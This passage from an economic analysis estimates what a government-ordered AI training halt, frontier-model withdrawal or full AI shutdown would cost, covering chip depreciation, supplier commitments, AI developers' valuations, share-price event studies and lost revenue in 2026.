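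Some reports give larger totals. Tom's Hardware puts all of Nvidia's commitments at $540 billion, while Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* puts them at $518 billion. The $540 billion includes the supply commitments, $32 billion of agreements with cloud companies and $118 billion of guarantees, most of them for data centres in Ohio that OpenAI will rent. ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026) says the Ohio guarantees take effect only as each building is finished, starting in the fiscal year that begins in early 2028. A withdrawal before then would probably stop construction before the Ohio guarantees took effect, so they don't belong in an estimate for 2026.

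AWS plans to install another 2 million GPUs by mid-2028, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). Nvidia expects to earn $150–200 billion from about 1.5 million GPUs at the Ohio site, or $100,000–133,000 for each GPU with its networking and other equipment. If AWS pays similar prices, its order is worth $200–267 billion. This overlaps with Nvidia's $390 billion, because Nvidia orders components to fill its customers' orders.

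The loss on all these orders would be far below their face value, since suppliers can stop work. If suppliers have already spent half of the $69 billion due by late January and very little of the rest, the loss would be about $35 billion, minus whatever they can recover through resale.

Nvidia has been through something like this on a small scale. In April 2025 the American government began to require licences for exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and components it had agreed to buy, and reversed only $180 million of it, or 4%, in the following quarter. The government later allowed some sales, but they came to only about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, according to VectorShift, a software company that summarises earnings calls. Nvidia blamed geopolitics and Chinese competition. Because the H20 had only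 one market, its case is a much better guide to a full shutdown than to a training halt, in which chips would still have many permitted uses.

### Book value by year of purchase

Companies usually value servers by straight-line depreciation, which spreads the purchase price evenly over the expected life:

Remaining book value = cost × (1 − age ÷ expected life)

The table applies this to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, using their combined capex of about $250 billion for 2024, $410 billion for 2025 and $730 billion for 2026. The assumptions are that 55% of capex went on short-lived equipment, that the companies bought everything in the middle of each year, and that old equipment has no scrap value.

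| Year of purchase | Cost of equipment, $ billion | Left at end of 2026, three-year life | Left, five-year life | Left, six-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 138 | 23 | 69 | 80 |
| 2025 | 226 | 113 | 158 | 169 |
| 2026 | 402 | 335 | 361 | 368 |
| Total (rounded) | 765 | 470 | 588 | 617 |

Assuming a five-year life, the equipment has a remaining book value of about $590 billion. Shortening the assumed life from six years to three lowers the total by only 24%, because the companies bought more than half of the equipment in 2026 and that part is still nearly new.

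Some of this equipment is ordinary servers, which could keep running even in a full AI shutdown. With the same AI shares and equipment split as in the estimate for data-centre sites, the AI equipment cost $634 billion and has a remaining book value of $504 billion. The loss estimates below start from the book value.

Owners other than the four companies also hold a good deal of AI equipment. In the October quarter, the largest cloud and internet companies accounted for only $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue. Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the last quarter of its fiscal year to January 2027. If data-centre sales keep their 93% share of revenue, they should total about $393 billion for the year. Adding competitors' sales, based on Lee and Greenbaum's market-share figure, gives $524 billion, which is 1.4 times the four companies' AI equipment spending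 for 2026. If that ratio also held in earlier years, AI equipment worldwide has a book value of about $700 billion.

### Whether chips last three years or six

Technology companies disagree about how long servers last. Microsoft and Alphabet extended the accounting life of their servers to six years in 2022 and 2023. In January 2025, Amazon shortened the life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half. The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that AI chips last two or three years and that technology companies were overstating their profits by spreading the cost over too many years. Epoch AI estimates a typical lifespan of three to six years.

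Nvidia's main evidence that its chips have long lives is that customers still use old ones. According to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 results, the installed base was "fully utilized", including the Ampere generation, which dates from 2020. This shows that the old chips still work and have users, but not how much those users pay. A chip can be in constant use while earning a small fraction of its original rent.

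Whether an owner should replace a working chip depends partly on whether the site has spare power. Suppose, using invented figures for rent and power, that an old chip rents for $1 an hour and uses ten cents of electricity. A new chip rents for $5 an hour and draws as much power as two old ones. If the site has spare power, the owner should keep the old chip running for years. If it has none, replacing two old chips with one new one raises income by $3 an hour, or about $26,000 a year. At Lee and Greenbaum's price of $80,500, the new chip pays for itself in roughly three years. The industry has recently had a shortage of power, which shortens chip lives, and a shortage of new chips, which lengthens them.

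Rental prices have also both fallen and risen. In June 2025, less than two years after it first offered H100s, AWS cut their list price by about 44%, roughly the drop that a useful life of four or five years would imply. In January 2026 it raised the price of reserved time on the newer H200 by about 15%. Burry's critics can cite that increase, but it came during a shortage that a withdrawal order would end.

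Public resale prices are scarce and mostly come from small lots, but the cost of buying the same computing power new puts a rough ceiling on a used chip's value. If companies spent $524 billion in 2026 on 46 million H100 equivalents, as the extrapolations above imply, each equivalent cost about $11,400. Scher and colleagues' price for an H100 in 2025 was $31,250. A chip bought for that much in mid-2024 would therefore be worth at most about 36% of its purchase price by the end of 2026. Straight-line depreciation leaves 17% with a three-year life, 50% with five years and 58% with six, so the estimate suggests a life of about four years, though it could easily be wrong by a year in either direction. Old chips are worth less because they use more electricity for the same work, but buyers who can't get new chips may pay more than the ceiling.

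A four-year life would reduce the value of the four companies' AI equipment from $504 billion to $471 billion. The change to the total is small, but it could matter a lot to an owner with mostly older chips. A company that assumes a six-year life reports higher profits today, and could claim a higher book value in a buyout if the government paid on that basis. Government valuers would therefore have a strong reason to argue for a shorter life, as Burry does.

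### What chips could still earn under each scope

A training halt cuts demand from one group of customers, the frontier labs. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used fewer than 4 million of the 16 million H100 equivalents in operation, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. Google DeepMind used slightly under half of Google's total. The labs' share may well have grown since, but they also use many of their chips to run finished models, which a training halt permits. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) tracks use separately from ownership. This matters because a cloud company can own a chip that only one lab rents, and the owner bears the loss when that lab stops training.

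How far rents fall depends on how readily the remaining customers use more computing when it gets cheaper. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, here written *e*. An elasticity of 1 means that a 1% fall in rent raises use by about 1%. If the order removes a share *s* of demand and owners rent out all their chips anyway, then:

Rent afterwards ÷ rent before = (1 − *s*)^(1/*e*)

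Removing a quarter of demand lowers rents by 25% if the elasticity is 1, and by 44% if it is 0.5. The table assumes elasticities between those two values and treats a chip's value as proportional to its rent. Assuming proportionality slightly understates the loss, because the electricity bill doesn't fall with the rent. But customers waiting for chips would take some of the freed capacity at the old price.

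| Scope | Assumed share of demand removed | Loss of chip value | Four companies, $ billion | All owners, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training halt | 10–20% | 10–36% | 50–180 | 70–250 |
| Frontier-model withdrawal | 25–45% | 25–70% | 125–350 | 175–490 |
| Full AI shutdown | all | 90–100% | 455–505 | 630–700 |

The range for a frontier-model withdrawal is wide because, as with the sites, the loss depends on how many users would accept an older model.

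In a full shutdown, the 10% salvage value at the top of the range comes from parts. A buyer could reuse a server's ordinary processors, storage drives and some of its memory. The fastest memory can't be reused because manufacturers bond it into the same package as the AI processor.

After a training halt, Nvidia could cut its prices by more than a third and still sell its chips well above cost, so a hardware bill would include nothing for its finished stock. A full shutdown would make finished chips worthless. If Nvidia recovered between nothing and 40% of the cost of its materials and half-made products, and its inventory were still split as it was in July, it would lose $27–40 billion. Adding competitors' losses in proportion would bring the total for chip designers to about $35–55 billion.

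### Why a pause also destroys value

The rent from a working chip normally covers its loss of value, but a chip that is switched off loses value nearly as fast and earns nothing. If the chips last five years, a full-shutdown pause would cost the four companies about $127 billion a year in lost value of AI equipment, and all owners together about $175 billion a year, or $15 billion a month. After two years, the world's $700 billion of AI equipment would have lost half its value, even if every chip still worked perfectly when the pause ended.

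Obsolescence causes most of this loss in value, so its size depends on what chip designers do during the pause. If Nvidia keeps developing and stockpiling better chips, old chips will have to compete with all of the new ones at once when the pause ends, and their owners might lose more than the straight-line estimate suggests. If the order also stops the production of new chips, old ones should keep more of their value, but the factories would bear losses instead.

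A government could reduce the cost by letting owners run the chips on approved work, such as weather forecasting or drug research, as long as inspectors could confirm what the chips were doing. Even work that paid little would offset part of the $15 billion a month.

### Factories and memory lines

Factories are more exposed to a narrow withdrawal than data centres are, because factories depend on growing demand. On the extrapolation above, companies bought 46 million H100 equivalents in 2026, which brought the total to 66 million. Suppose a training halt left every installed chip fully occupied but stopped demand from growing. If chips last five years, owners would replace about 13 million a year on average, 71% less than they bought in 2026. Replacement would start even lower because few of the chips are old, so much of the AI supply chain could sit idle.

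How much of that capacity would be stranded depends on what else it can make:

- **Processor factories.** TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, uses similar production lines for phone and computer processors. The machines could switch, but phone makers would not need that much extra capacity, so TSMC would probably run some lines below capacity and delay new ones.
- **Memory lines.** AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, made by stacking ordinary kinds of memory chip. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron could return the lines that make those chips to memory for phones and computers within months. The stacking and testing equipment has few other uses.
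- **Advanced packaging.** This step joins processors and memory into one unit, mostly for AI and other high-performance chips. Hardwareluxx reports agreements of nearly $3 billion between Nvidia and the packaging company Amkor, and further billions of investment at its competitor SPIL. These plants would probably lose the largest share of their value.
- **Substrates.** These are the layered boards under the chips. Kinsus plans to expand its capacity for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the present level. Ordinary computer processors use similar boards, though hardly in such quantities.

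Memory accounts for most of the recent growth in Nvidia's orders from suppliers, and it is the easiest product to redirect because other buyers are short of it. Nvidia said in August that high memory prices had slowed sales of consumer PCs, and Micron's chief executive said in September that customers had contracted for more than 75% of the next year's output, according to finanzen.at's *Nvidia Is Reserving Memory Years Ahead. Here's What That Means for Micron* (2026). After a withdrawal, memory makers would sell to PC and phone companies at lower prices.

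Whether that counts as a loss depends on the type of bill. Suppose a memory maker has a $10 billion contract with Nvidia that would take $5 billion to fill, and could instead sell ordinary memory from the same line for $6 billion at the same cost. Its profit would fall from $5 billion to $1 billion. A hardware bill would include nothing for this, because the line still covers its costs, while a market-value bill would have to include the missing $4 billion. People buying phones and computers would gain part of that $4 billion through lower memory prices.

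Nvidia may bear some of the suppliers' losses. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November that the company could offer suppliers prepayments or other financial help to expand faster. If Nvidia has already paid for part of a packaging plant, the supplier's loss is smaller by that amount, so valuers would need to see the contracts before governments pay either company.

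## Company valuations and the part that depends on frontier AI

AI companies are worth far more than their equipment because investors expect large profits in later years. A government paying market value would have to cover those expected profits, and the amount would be very hard to determine. In the autumn of 2026, a single company's value could change by hundreds of billions of dollars within days.

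### What the AI developers are worth

Google and Meta develop frontier models inside much larger businesses. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which has merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI, have their own valuations.

| Company | Latest valuation, $ billion | Date and type of price | Money raised, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,250 | November 2026, private funding round | at least 137 (2026 rounds only) |
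| Anthropic | 1,950 | 3 December 2026, share price | 259 |
| SpaceX with xAI | 1,790 | 30 November 2026, share price | at least 106 (June flotation and xAI's last private round) |

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. It then sought $30 billion or more at $1.4 trillion, but cut its target as technology shares fell (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*). Investors had paid in about $11 billion by 6 November and $15 billion by 12 November, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (24/7 Wall St., *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, 2026). The figures for the later round come from unnamed sources. OpenAI announced the March valuation itself, but *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (The Rio Times, 2026) found no written statement from the company about the later round.

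Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, and they began trading on 19 November. On 3 December they closed at $121.04, according to UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut*. That day, CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* put the company's value at roughly $1.63 trillion, while ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) put it at almost $2.2 trillion.

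The gap comes from the number of shares. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026) counts about 13.2 billion shares outstanding. The shares the banks later took up bring the total to 13.35 billion, which matches CNA's figure. Employees also hold 1.77 billion options to buy shares at an average of $2.91, and 1.07 billion share awards that they have not yet earned. Another 2.05 billion shares are reserved for future grants.

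At the 3 December price, about $250 billion of the headline value is for shares that nobody owns, which a government has no reason to pay for. Subtracting that amount, and what employees would pay to exercise their options, gives the $1.95 trillion in the table.

SpaceX listed in June at $135 a share and a valuation of $1.75 trillion. Its shares closed at $137.92 on 30 November, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Following SpaceX's Path. Should Investors Be Concerned?* (2026). At that price, the company is worth about $1.79 trillion if the number of shares has not changed. Nobody can work out xAI's value from the share price, because SpaceX already had a successful rocket business, as Tangermann (2026) points out in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*. AI probably accounts for a large part of SpaceX's value. The company plans to spend $278 billion in 2027 on its Colossus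 data centres, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Finance.ua.

### What investors paid in

Investors had put $141.1 billion into Anthropic by the middle of 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. The company then received $91.6 billion from its IPO and $26.0 billion from a private sale of shares at the same price, according to overfeed.news' *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering* (2026), bringing the total to about $259 billion. This excludes about $2 billion that the co-founders received from selling their own shares.

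Anthropic still has nearly all the money investors have paid in. It held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and the November sales would have raised that to about $249 billion, ignoring what it has earned or spent since. The $80.7 billion net loss it reported for the first half of the year is mostly an accounting entry, because the company had borrowed through notes that convert into shares, and those notes rose in value as the shares did. If governments closed Anthropic and it returned its cash to shareholders, they would recover about 96% of everything investors had ever paid in, so compensation based on invested capital would need only about $10 billion of public money.

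Shareholders might not get the cash, however. Anthropic has promised to buy nearly $900 billion of computing from partners such as Amazon and Google, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. Unless the withdrawal order cancelled those contracts, the suppliers would have a claim on the cash before shareholders.

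A buyout that repaid only invested capital would also treat recent buyers harshly. Anthropic's $259 billion is about $19 per outstanding share. Someone who bought at $121 in December paid most of that money to an earlier shareholder, not to Anthropic, and would lose more than $100 a share. Many of these buyers will not have chosen to invest in AI. A research firm quoted by The Korea Times expected index-tracking funds, which hold whatever is in the index, to buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year.

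OpenAI probably has much less of its money left, since Mint reports that its losses deepened while Anthropic made a small operating profit. Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI's March round, and Nvidia and SoftBank committed $30 billion each, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). For SpaceX, the table adds the $20 billion that xAI raised in its last private round to the $85.7 billion from SpaceX's flotation (Moran, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, 2026). Including earlier rounds would raise both companies' totals.

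### Why a private valuation can be too high

The headline valuation of a private company is the price of its newest share multiplied by its total number of shares. This is accurate only if every share is worth the same, but new investors usually buy preferred shares, which carry rights that ordinary shares lack, such as getting their money back first if the company does badly.

Suppose a company with 900 ordinary shares raises $100 million by selling 100 preferred shares at $1 million each. At that price, its 1,000 shares give it a headline valuation of $1 billion. The company has an even chance of ending up worth $1 billion or $100 million. In the good case, the new investors' tenth is worth $100 million. In the bad case, they are paid first and take the whole $100 million. They get their money back either way, so the price is fair to them. The ordinary shareholders get $900 million or nothing,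 which is worth $450 million on average. The whole company is therefore worth $550 million, a little over half the headline valuation.

*Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2020) applied this reasoning to 135 American private companies with headline valuations above $1 billion. It used the terms in legal filings to value each class of share and found that headline valuations were on average 48% above fair value. The same correction would reduce OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation to about $845 billion, but it is probably too large for OpenAI, because preferred shareholders' right to get their money back matters little while a company is very likely to stay worth several times what investors paid in. That right would matter much more after a withdrawal, when preferred shareholders could take most of the remaining value. A government that paid every OpenAI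 shareholder the latest round's price would overpay the holders of ordinary shares.

The latest price also comes from a very small sale. The $15 billion that OpenAI had raised by mid-November bought about 1.2% of the company, and the rest might not sell at the same price. Some buyers are also suppliers, which can afford to pay a little too much for shares if the company spends the money on their products. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC all bought shares in Anthropic's private sale, and several of them supply Anthropic with chips or computing.

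By contrast, investors in Anthropic's last private round, in May 2026, paid $58.90 a share after adjusting for a later share split, 29% less than the flotation price. This is only one company, and its revenue grew quickly between the round and the flotation. The problem of share classes has also largely gone now that Anthropic is listed. Its two main classes of share have identical rights apart from voting and conversion, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

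### What the developers would lose

Anthropic's $1.95 trillion valuation includes $249 billion of cash, which leaves about $1.7 trillion for the business itself. That is 25 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, so most of the value depends on future growth, which a training halt would threaten.

If Anthropic's revenue stopped growing and investors valued the business at five to ten times revenue (an assumed range for a mature technology company), it would be worth $340–680 billion, a loss of 60–80%. The loss could be much smaller, because the company could continue to find new customers for its existing models, it would save the cost of training, and no rival could overtake it with a better model. If revenue doubled before levelling off, the loss would be about 20% at a valuation of ten times revenue.

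The table applies these percentages to Anthropic and OpenAI together. It uses OpenAI's headline valuation without deducting its cash. The assumed loss from a frontier-model withdrawal is 70–95%, because both companies could still sell older models but would face many competitors with similar ones.

| Scope | Assumed loss of business value | Anthropic and OpenAI, $ trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Training halt | 20–80% | 0.6–2.4 |
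| Frontier-model withdrawal | 70–95% | 2.1–2.8 |
| Full AI shutdown | 100% | about 3.0 |

Shareholders of these two companies could thus lose about four times the roughly $700 billion book value of all the AI equipment in the world. The choice of scope also matters less to them than to chip owners, because even a training halt could destroy most of a developer's market value, though it would leave most of the hardware's value intact.

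### Separating AI from the rest of a listed company

For Nvidia, the cloud companies and the chip makers, valuers first have to work out how much of the share price depends on AI. One way is to value each business segment as if it were a separate company. This is easiest for Nvidia, whose data-centre business brought in 93% of its revenue in the October quarter. If investors value each dollar of revenue equally, 93% of its market value depends on data centres. Only a full shutdown would put all of that value at risk, because the chips would still run older models under the other two scopes.

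The part of Alphabet's value that depends on AI is harder to isolate. Chittum reports that a fall of almost 13% erased $500 billion of the company's market value in October, which implies that it was worth about $3.35 trillion afterwards. Search brought in $63.4 billion in the quarter, or $254 billion a year at that rate. If search is worth six to nine times its annual revenue (again an assumption), it accounts for $1.5–2.3 trillion. The remaining $1.1–1.8 trillion includes AI, but also YouTube and ordinary cloud computing.

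A withdrawal might even help part of Alphabet. Chittum quotes investors' worries that AI is "cannibalizing" the search business, and Finance.ua reports that Alphabet's managers admit AI answers do not yet earn as much advertising income as ordinary search links. If governments withdrew the best chatbots, some users would go back to ordinary search. A valuer who counted only the segments that lose value would therefore overstate the cost of a buyout.

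For memory makers, the error would be in the opposite direction, because a withdrawal would also lower the price of the ordinary memory they sell for phones and computers.

Another way is to estimate what the company would have been worth without the AI boom. The valuer takes its value or revenue from before the boom, projects it forward at the growth rate of comparable companies without AI business, and attributes anything above that projection to AI. Amazon's AWS had revenue of about $46 billion in the third quarter, 39% more than a year earlier. If it had grown 15% instead, an invented figure for ordinary cloud growth, its revenue would have been about $38 billion. The valuer would count the $8 billion difference, or 17% of the total, as AI business gained over the year.

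That is a low estimate of how much AWS depends on AI, because the company already had AI customers a year earlier and investors pay most for the fastest-growing business. The result also depends on the starting date and the comparison companies. A broad share index is a poor benchmark because AI companies now make up a large part of it. It might also overvalue the ordinary business, since HeadTopics' *US tech stocks plunge as midterm wins for AI critics spark sell-off* reports that one common measure of share prices relative to profits had reached its highest level since 2000.

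### Reading the loss from share prices

A third method avoids company accounts altogether and looks at how prices react to news. Suppose a group of companies is worth *V* if governments leave AI alone, and loses *L* if they order a withdrawal. If investors put the probability of withdrawal at *p* and care only about the average outcome, they will pay:

Price = *V* − *p* × *L*

News that raises *p* lowers the price by *L* times the change, which gives the event formula:

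Implied loss = fall in price ÷ change in the probability of withdrawal

In a hypothetical example, the companies lose $300 billion of market value on the day the probability of withdrawal rises from 2% to 7%. Dividing $300 billion by this increase of five percentage points (0.05) gives $6 trillion.

The weakest part of this calculation is the probability, which nobody can observe directly. A rise of two percentage points would imply a loss of $15 trillion, while a rise of 15 points would imply a loss of $2 trillion. A betting market on the specific order would help, but only if enough people traded in it to make its prices reliable.

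News about withdrawal also tends to change the odds of milder rules. Suppose the same announcement made limits on data-centre construction 20 percentage points more likely, and those limits would cost the companies $1 trillion. That added risk would account for $200 billion of the $300 billion fall, leaving $100 billion for the withdrawal. The implied loss from withdrawal would then drop from $6 trillion to $2 trillion.

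Expected compensation also lowers the estimate. If investors think a government would refund half of their loss, share prices will reflect only the other half, so a true loss of $12 trillion would look like $6 trillion. Share prices therefore become a worse guide to the cost of a buyout as the buyout becomes more credible.

Some news makes AI look both more dangerous and more valuable. finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Has Risen 4 Days in a Row* (2026) lists a Financial Times headline of 1 December about Anthropic finding a theoretical way to solve mathematics used in encryption. Such a discovery could make governments more willing to step in, but it also suggests a more capable product. Anthropic's shares rose 4% that day. A valuer who applied the formula to that rise would reach the absurd conclusion that a withdrawal makes the company more valuable.

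### The market falls of autumn 2026

Share prices also move for reasons unrelated to government policy. Alphabet had the worst trading day in its history after publishing its third-quarter results in October, mostly because its profits and search revenue disappointed investors. Large technology companies together lost almost $900 billion after their results, according to Finance.ua. Alphabet's loss alone was bigger than the $300 billion fall in the example. If unrelated movements can add or subtract $300 billion on any given day, the implied loss could be anywhere between nothing and $12 trillion.

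Economists usually try to remove such movements by subtracting the fall in value of similar companies that the news does not affect. But few large technology companies are unaffected by AI, and a fall in the whole market may be part of the damage.

The closest thing to a real test came on 5 November, when the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, fell 6.4%. Two days earlier, Democrats had won both houses of Congress and several governorships. Some of the winners had promised to limit data centres, and Texas's governor-elect had pledged to halt new construction, but nobody had yet enacted any new rule. About 40% of planned American data-centre capacity was in states where newly elected governors had promised to stop or pause such projects, according to Hindustan Times' *How Democrats' US midterm victory triggered a global tech stock rout*.

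Estimates of the market value lost vary with the companies counted. NPR's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026) puts the loss at more than $2 trillion, and HeadTopics puts it at more than $3.2 trillion for the whole American market. IBTimes UK's *Tech Stocks Just Crashed by $2.3 Trillion* (2026) puts it at about $2.5 trillion for the Nasdaq 100, although its headline figure is $2.3 trillion.

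Applying the formula to the whole fall gives an impossible answer. If the election raised the probability of a withdrawal by five points, a $2.5 trillion fall would imply a loss of $50 trillion. But the whole index was worth only about $39 trillion beforehand, since the $2.5 trillion was a 6.4% fall. Most of the fall must have had other causes.

The most obvious explanation for the fall in share prices is that investors expected slower construction. An analyst quoted in *Democrats' election win spooks AI investors, hammering stocks* (2026) thought the newly elected politicians were unlikely to stop the build-out, but said that any slowdown would worry investors. If the election made serious limits on construction 50 percentage points more likely, the fall would imply that such limits cost these companies about $5 trillion. That is a lot for a policy much milder than any of the three scopes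 of withdrawal, so investors may have overreacted or may have been responding to something else as well.

The fall had several other possible causes. Qualcomm, a chip company, had just published weak results. Nam reports in *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* that Tesla and SpaceX fell especially sharply, partly because Musk had spent heavily on Republican candidates and investors expected Democrats to investigate his companies. The election's measured effect also depends on the day chosen. Prices had risen on 4 November, when investors already knew who had won, so measuring the effect on that day would have suggested that the election made technology companies more valuable.

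Prices did not recover quickly. American share indexes were at seven-month lows when Anthropic listed on 19 November (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Nvidia's chief executive had also resigned by then, so it is hard to attribute the longer decline to the election.

### How prices responded to companies' own pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in the summer of 2026, and on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the whole industry to slow down. Neither company had a daily share price at the time, but the prices investors said they would pay did not fall noticeably. In early October there was talk of valuing Anthropic at $2 trillion or more, about twice its May valuation. OpenAI's November round valued the company 47% higher than in March, even after the market had fallen.

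Anthropic's share price has given some direct evidence since the company listed. On the first day of trading, Amodei promised to pace training and release "as long as is necessary" to be confident that models are safe, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The shares opened 34% above the issue price and closed 17% above it. Investors had little reason to be surprised, because he had said similar things before. They may also have doubted that the promise would cost them much. thezvi reads the prospectus as showing that Anthropic does not intend to slow down unless its competitors do too.

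On 30 November Anthropic's shares rose 15.9%, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). A headline that day from the news agency dpa-AFX linked the rise to a delay of at least six weeks to an AI model. Amodei also published an essay on principles for AI legislation, and the investment bank Baird began recommending the shares with a target price of $125. The recommendation seems more likely than the delay to have caused the rise.

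Prices fell sharply when voters elected officials with the power to restrict data centres, but did not visibly fall when companies promised restraint. This may be because a company can end its own pause whenever it wants, but not a legal ban. However, there were only a handful of these events, other news could have affected prices at the time, and a mandatory pause might have a very different effect from a voluntary one.

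### Why the valuation date matters

A credible announcement lowers the market value of AI companies before any government pays anything, because investors account for policies before they are enacted. Suppose a hypothetical company is worth $1,000 billion if left alone and $300 billion after a withdrawal, so its owners would lose $700 billion. If governments announce that they are drafting an order, and investors see a 50% chance of it and expect no compensation, the company's market value falls to $650 billion. A government that based compensation on the value the day before the order would then pay the owners $350 billion, half of their actual loss.

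Investors who expect compensation will not sell so cheaply. But once an order is certain, a share is worth whatever the government will pay for it. If the government has promised to pay the market price on the eve of the order, that price is self-fulfilling, whether it values the company at $400 billion or $1,000 billion. Traders could push the price up at the taxpayer's expense, or a panic could wipe out the owners' compensation.

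Choosing a valuation date before the first credible announcement avoids both outcomes. It would also reduce panic selling, because shareholders would know that later prices didn't affect their payment. But if the government named the date late, the money could go to the wrong people. A pension fund might sell its shares in fear when the company was valued at $650 billion, and the speculator who bought them would collect compensation based on a valuation of $1,000 billion.

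An early date also has a drawback, because ordinary business news keeps changing what a company is worth. Between 25 November and 3 December, Anthropic's shares rose from a low of $73.85 to a close of $121.04, adding $630 billion to the value of its outstanding shares. SpaceX's shares fell 39% from their June peak to the end of November. An average price over several months would smooth out some of these swings and be harder to manipulate, but Anthropic has not been listed long enough to have one.

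The parties would probably also argue about when the first credible announcement took place. The law may set the date in some countries. Where it does not, owners could claim that the threat of regulation had already lowered their share prices on 5 November and ask for the previous day's price. Governments could answer that elections are an ordinary risk of doing business. The combined value of the Nasdaq 100 companies differed by about $2.5 trillion between the two dates, which are one trading day apart.

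## Revenue lost by sellers and value lost by users

A withdrawal would reduce or end the revenue that AI companies' share prices depend on. Their customers would also lose whatever AI was worth to them beyond the price they paid.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Anthropic's annual revenue run rate was about $81 billion on 31 October 2026, according to a company filing cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Anthropic calculates the figure by annualizing 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscriptions. It warns that nobody outside the company has verified the data and that actual revenue may differ materially. Its reported third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At that rate, revenue over a full year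 would be $68 billion.

OpenAI's revenue is much less certain. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025, as reported in Storyboard18's *OpenAI revenue tops $20 billion as computing capacity triples*. Later figures come from press reports:

- In August 2026, unnamed people told Bloomberg that it had passed $40 billion, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* (2026).
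- On 29 September, Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, gave a figure of nearly $70 billion, also from unnamed sources.
- In December, EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) put it at about $50 billion, unchanged from two months earlier and with quarterly performance nearly 20% below internal projections.

The last two reports give different figures for the end of September. Mills may be using a broader measure, such as one that includes signed contracts, or one of the reports may be wrong. The calculations below use the newer figure of $50 billion, which gives the two companies a combined run rate of $131 billion. If Mills is right, the total is about $20 billion higher. Financial Express cautions that the two companies may calculate their run rates differently.

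Most of what these developers pay cloud companies is already counted in that total. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. That was 58% of its revenue, and much of it went to suppliers such as Amazon and Google. Even if Anthropic had bought all its computing from AWS, it would have accounted for only about a fifth of AWS's $46 billion of revenue, which also includes ordinary cloud computing. The cloud companies also sell AI computing directly to other businesses, and those sales would be an additional loss in a full AI shutdown.

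### Why lost revenue is not lost profit

When a company stops selling something, it also stops paying some of the costs of supplying it. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, and running its models for customers cost $2.4 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). After subtracting that cost, partner fees and marketing, the company kept about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue. It spent more than that, mostly on developing new models, and made an operating loss of $693 million. A government that compensated Anthropic for its revenue over those six months would therefore have paid $16.3 billion to a company that was losing money.

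Anthropic's results also change quickly from one quarter to the next. The Tech Portal reports an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third. Sacra says Anthropic blamed the lower margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. A valuer's estimate of lost profit would therefore depend heavily on which quarter they used.

A training halt might raise profits at first. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use accounted for at least $5.9 billion of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of the year. If the company had avoided half of that and kept its revenue, it would have made an operating profit of about $2.3 billion. Shareholders could still lose heavily, because they paid for expected growth. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, calculated that Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion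 required annual revenue of $345–450 billion by 2030.

In a full AI shutdown, Anthropic would lose its entire $81 billion annual revenue run rate. At its first-half margins, about $53 billion a year would have been left for research and other expenses. The company would no longer need the research, but its contracts would determine whether it could stop paying for computing.

### Contract backlogs

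A backlog is money that customers have agreed to pay for goods or services they haven't yet received. Accountants call the contracted part "remaining performance obligations", which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) describes as customer arrangements awaiting revenue recognition. The same contract that looks like an asset to the seller is a promise to pay in the buyer's accounts.

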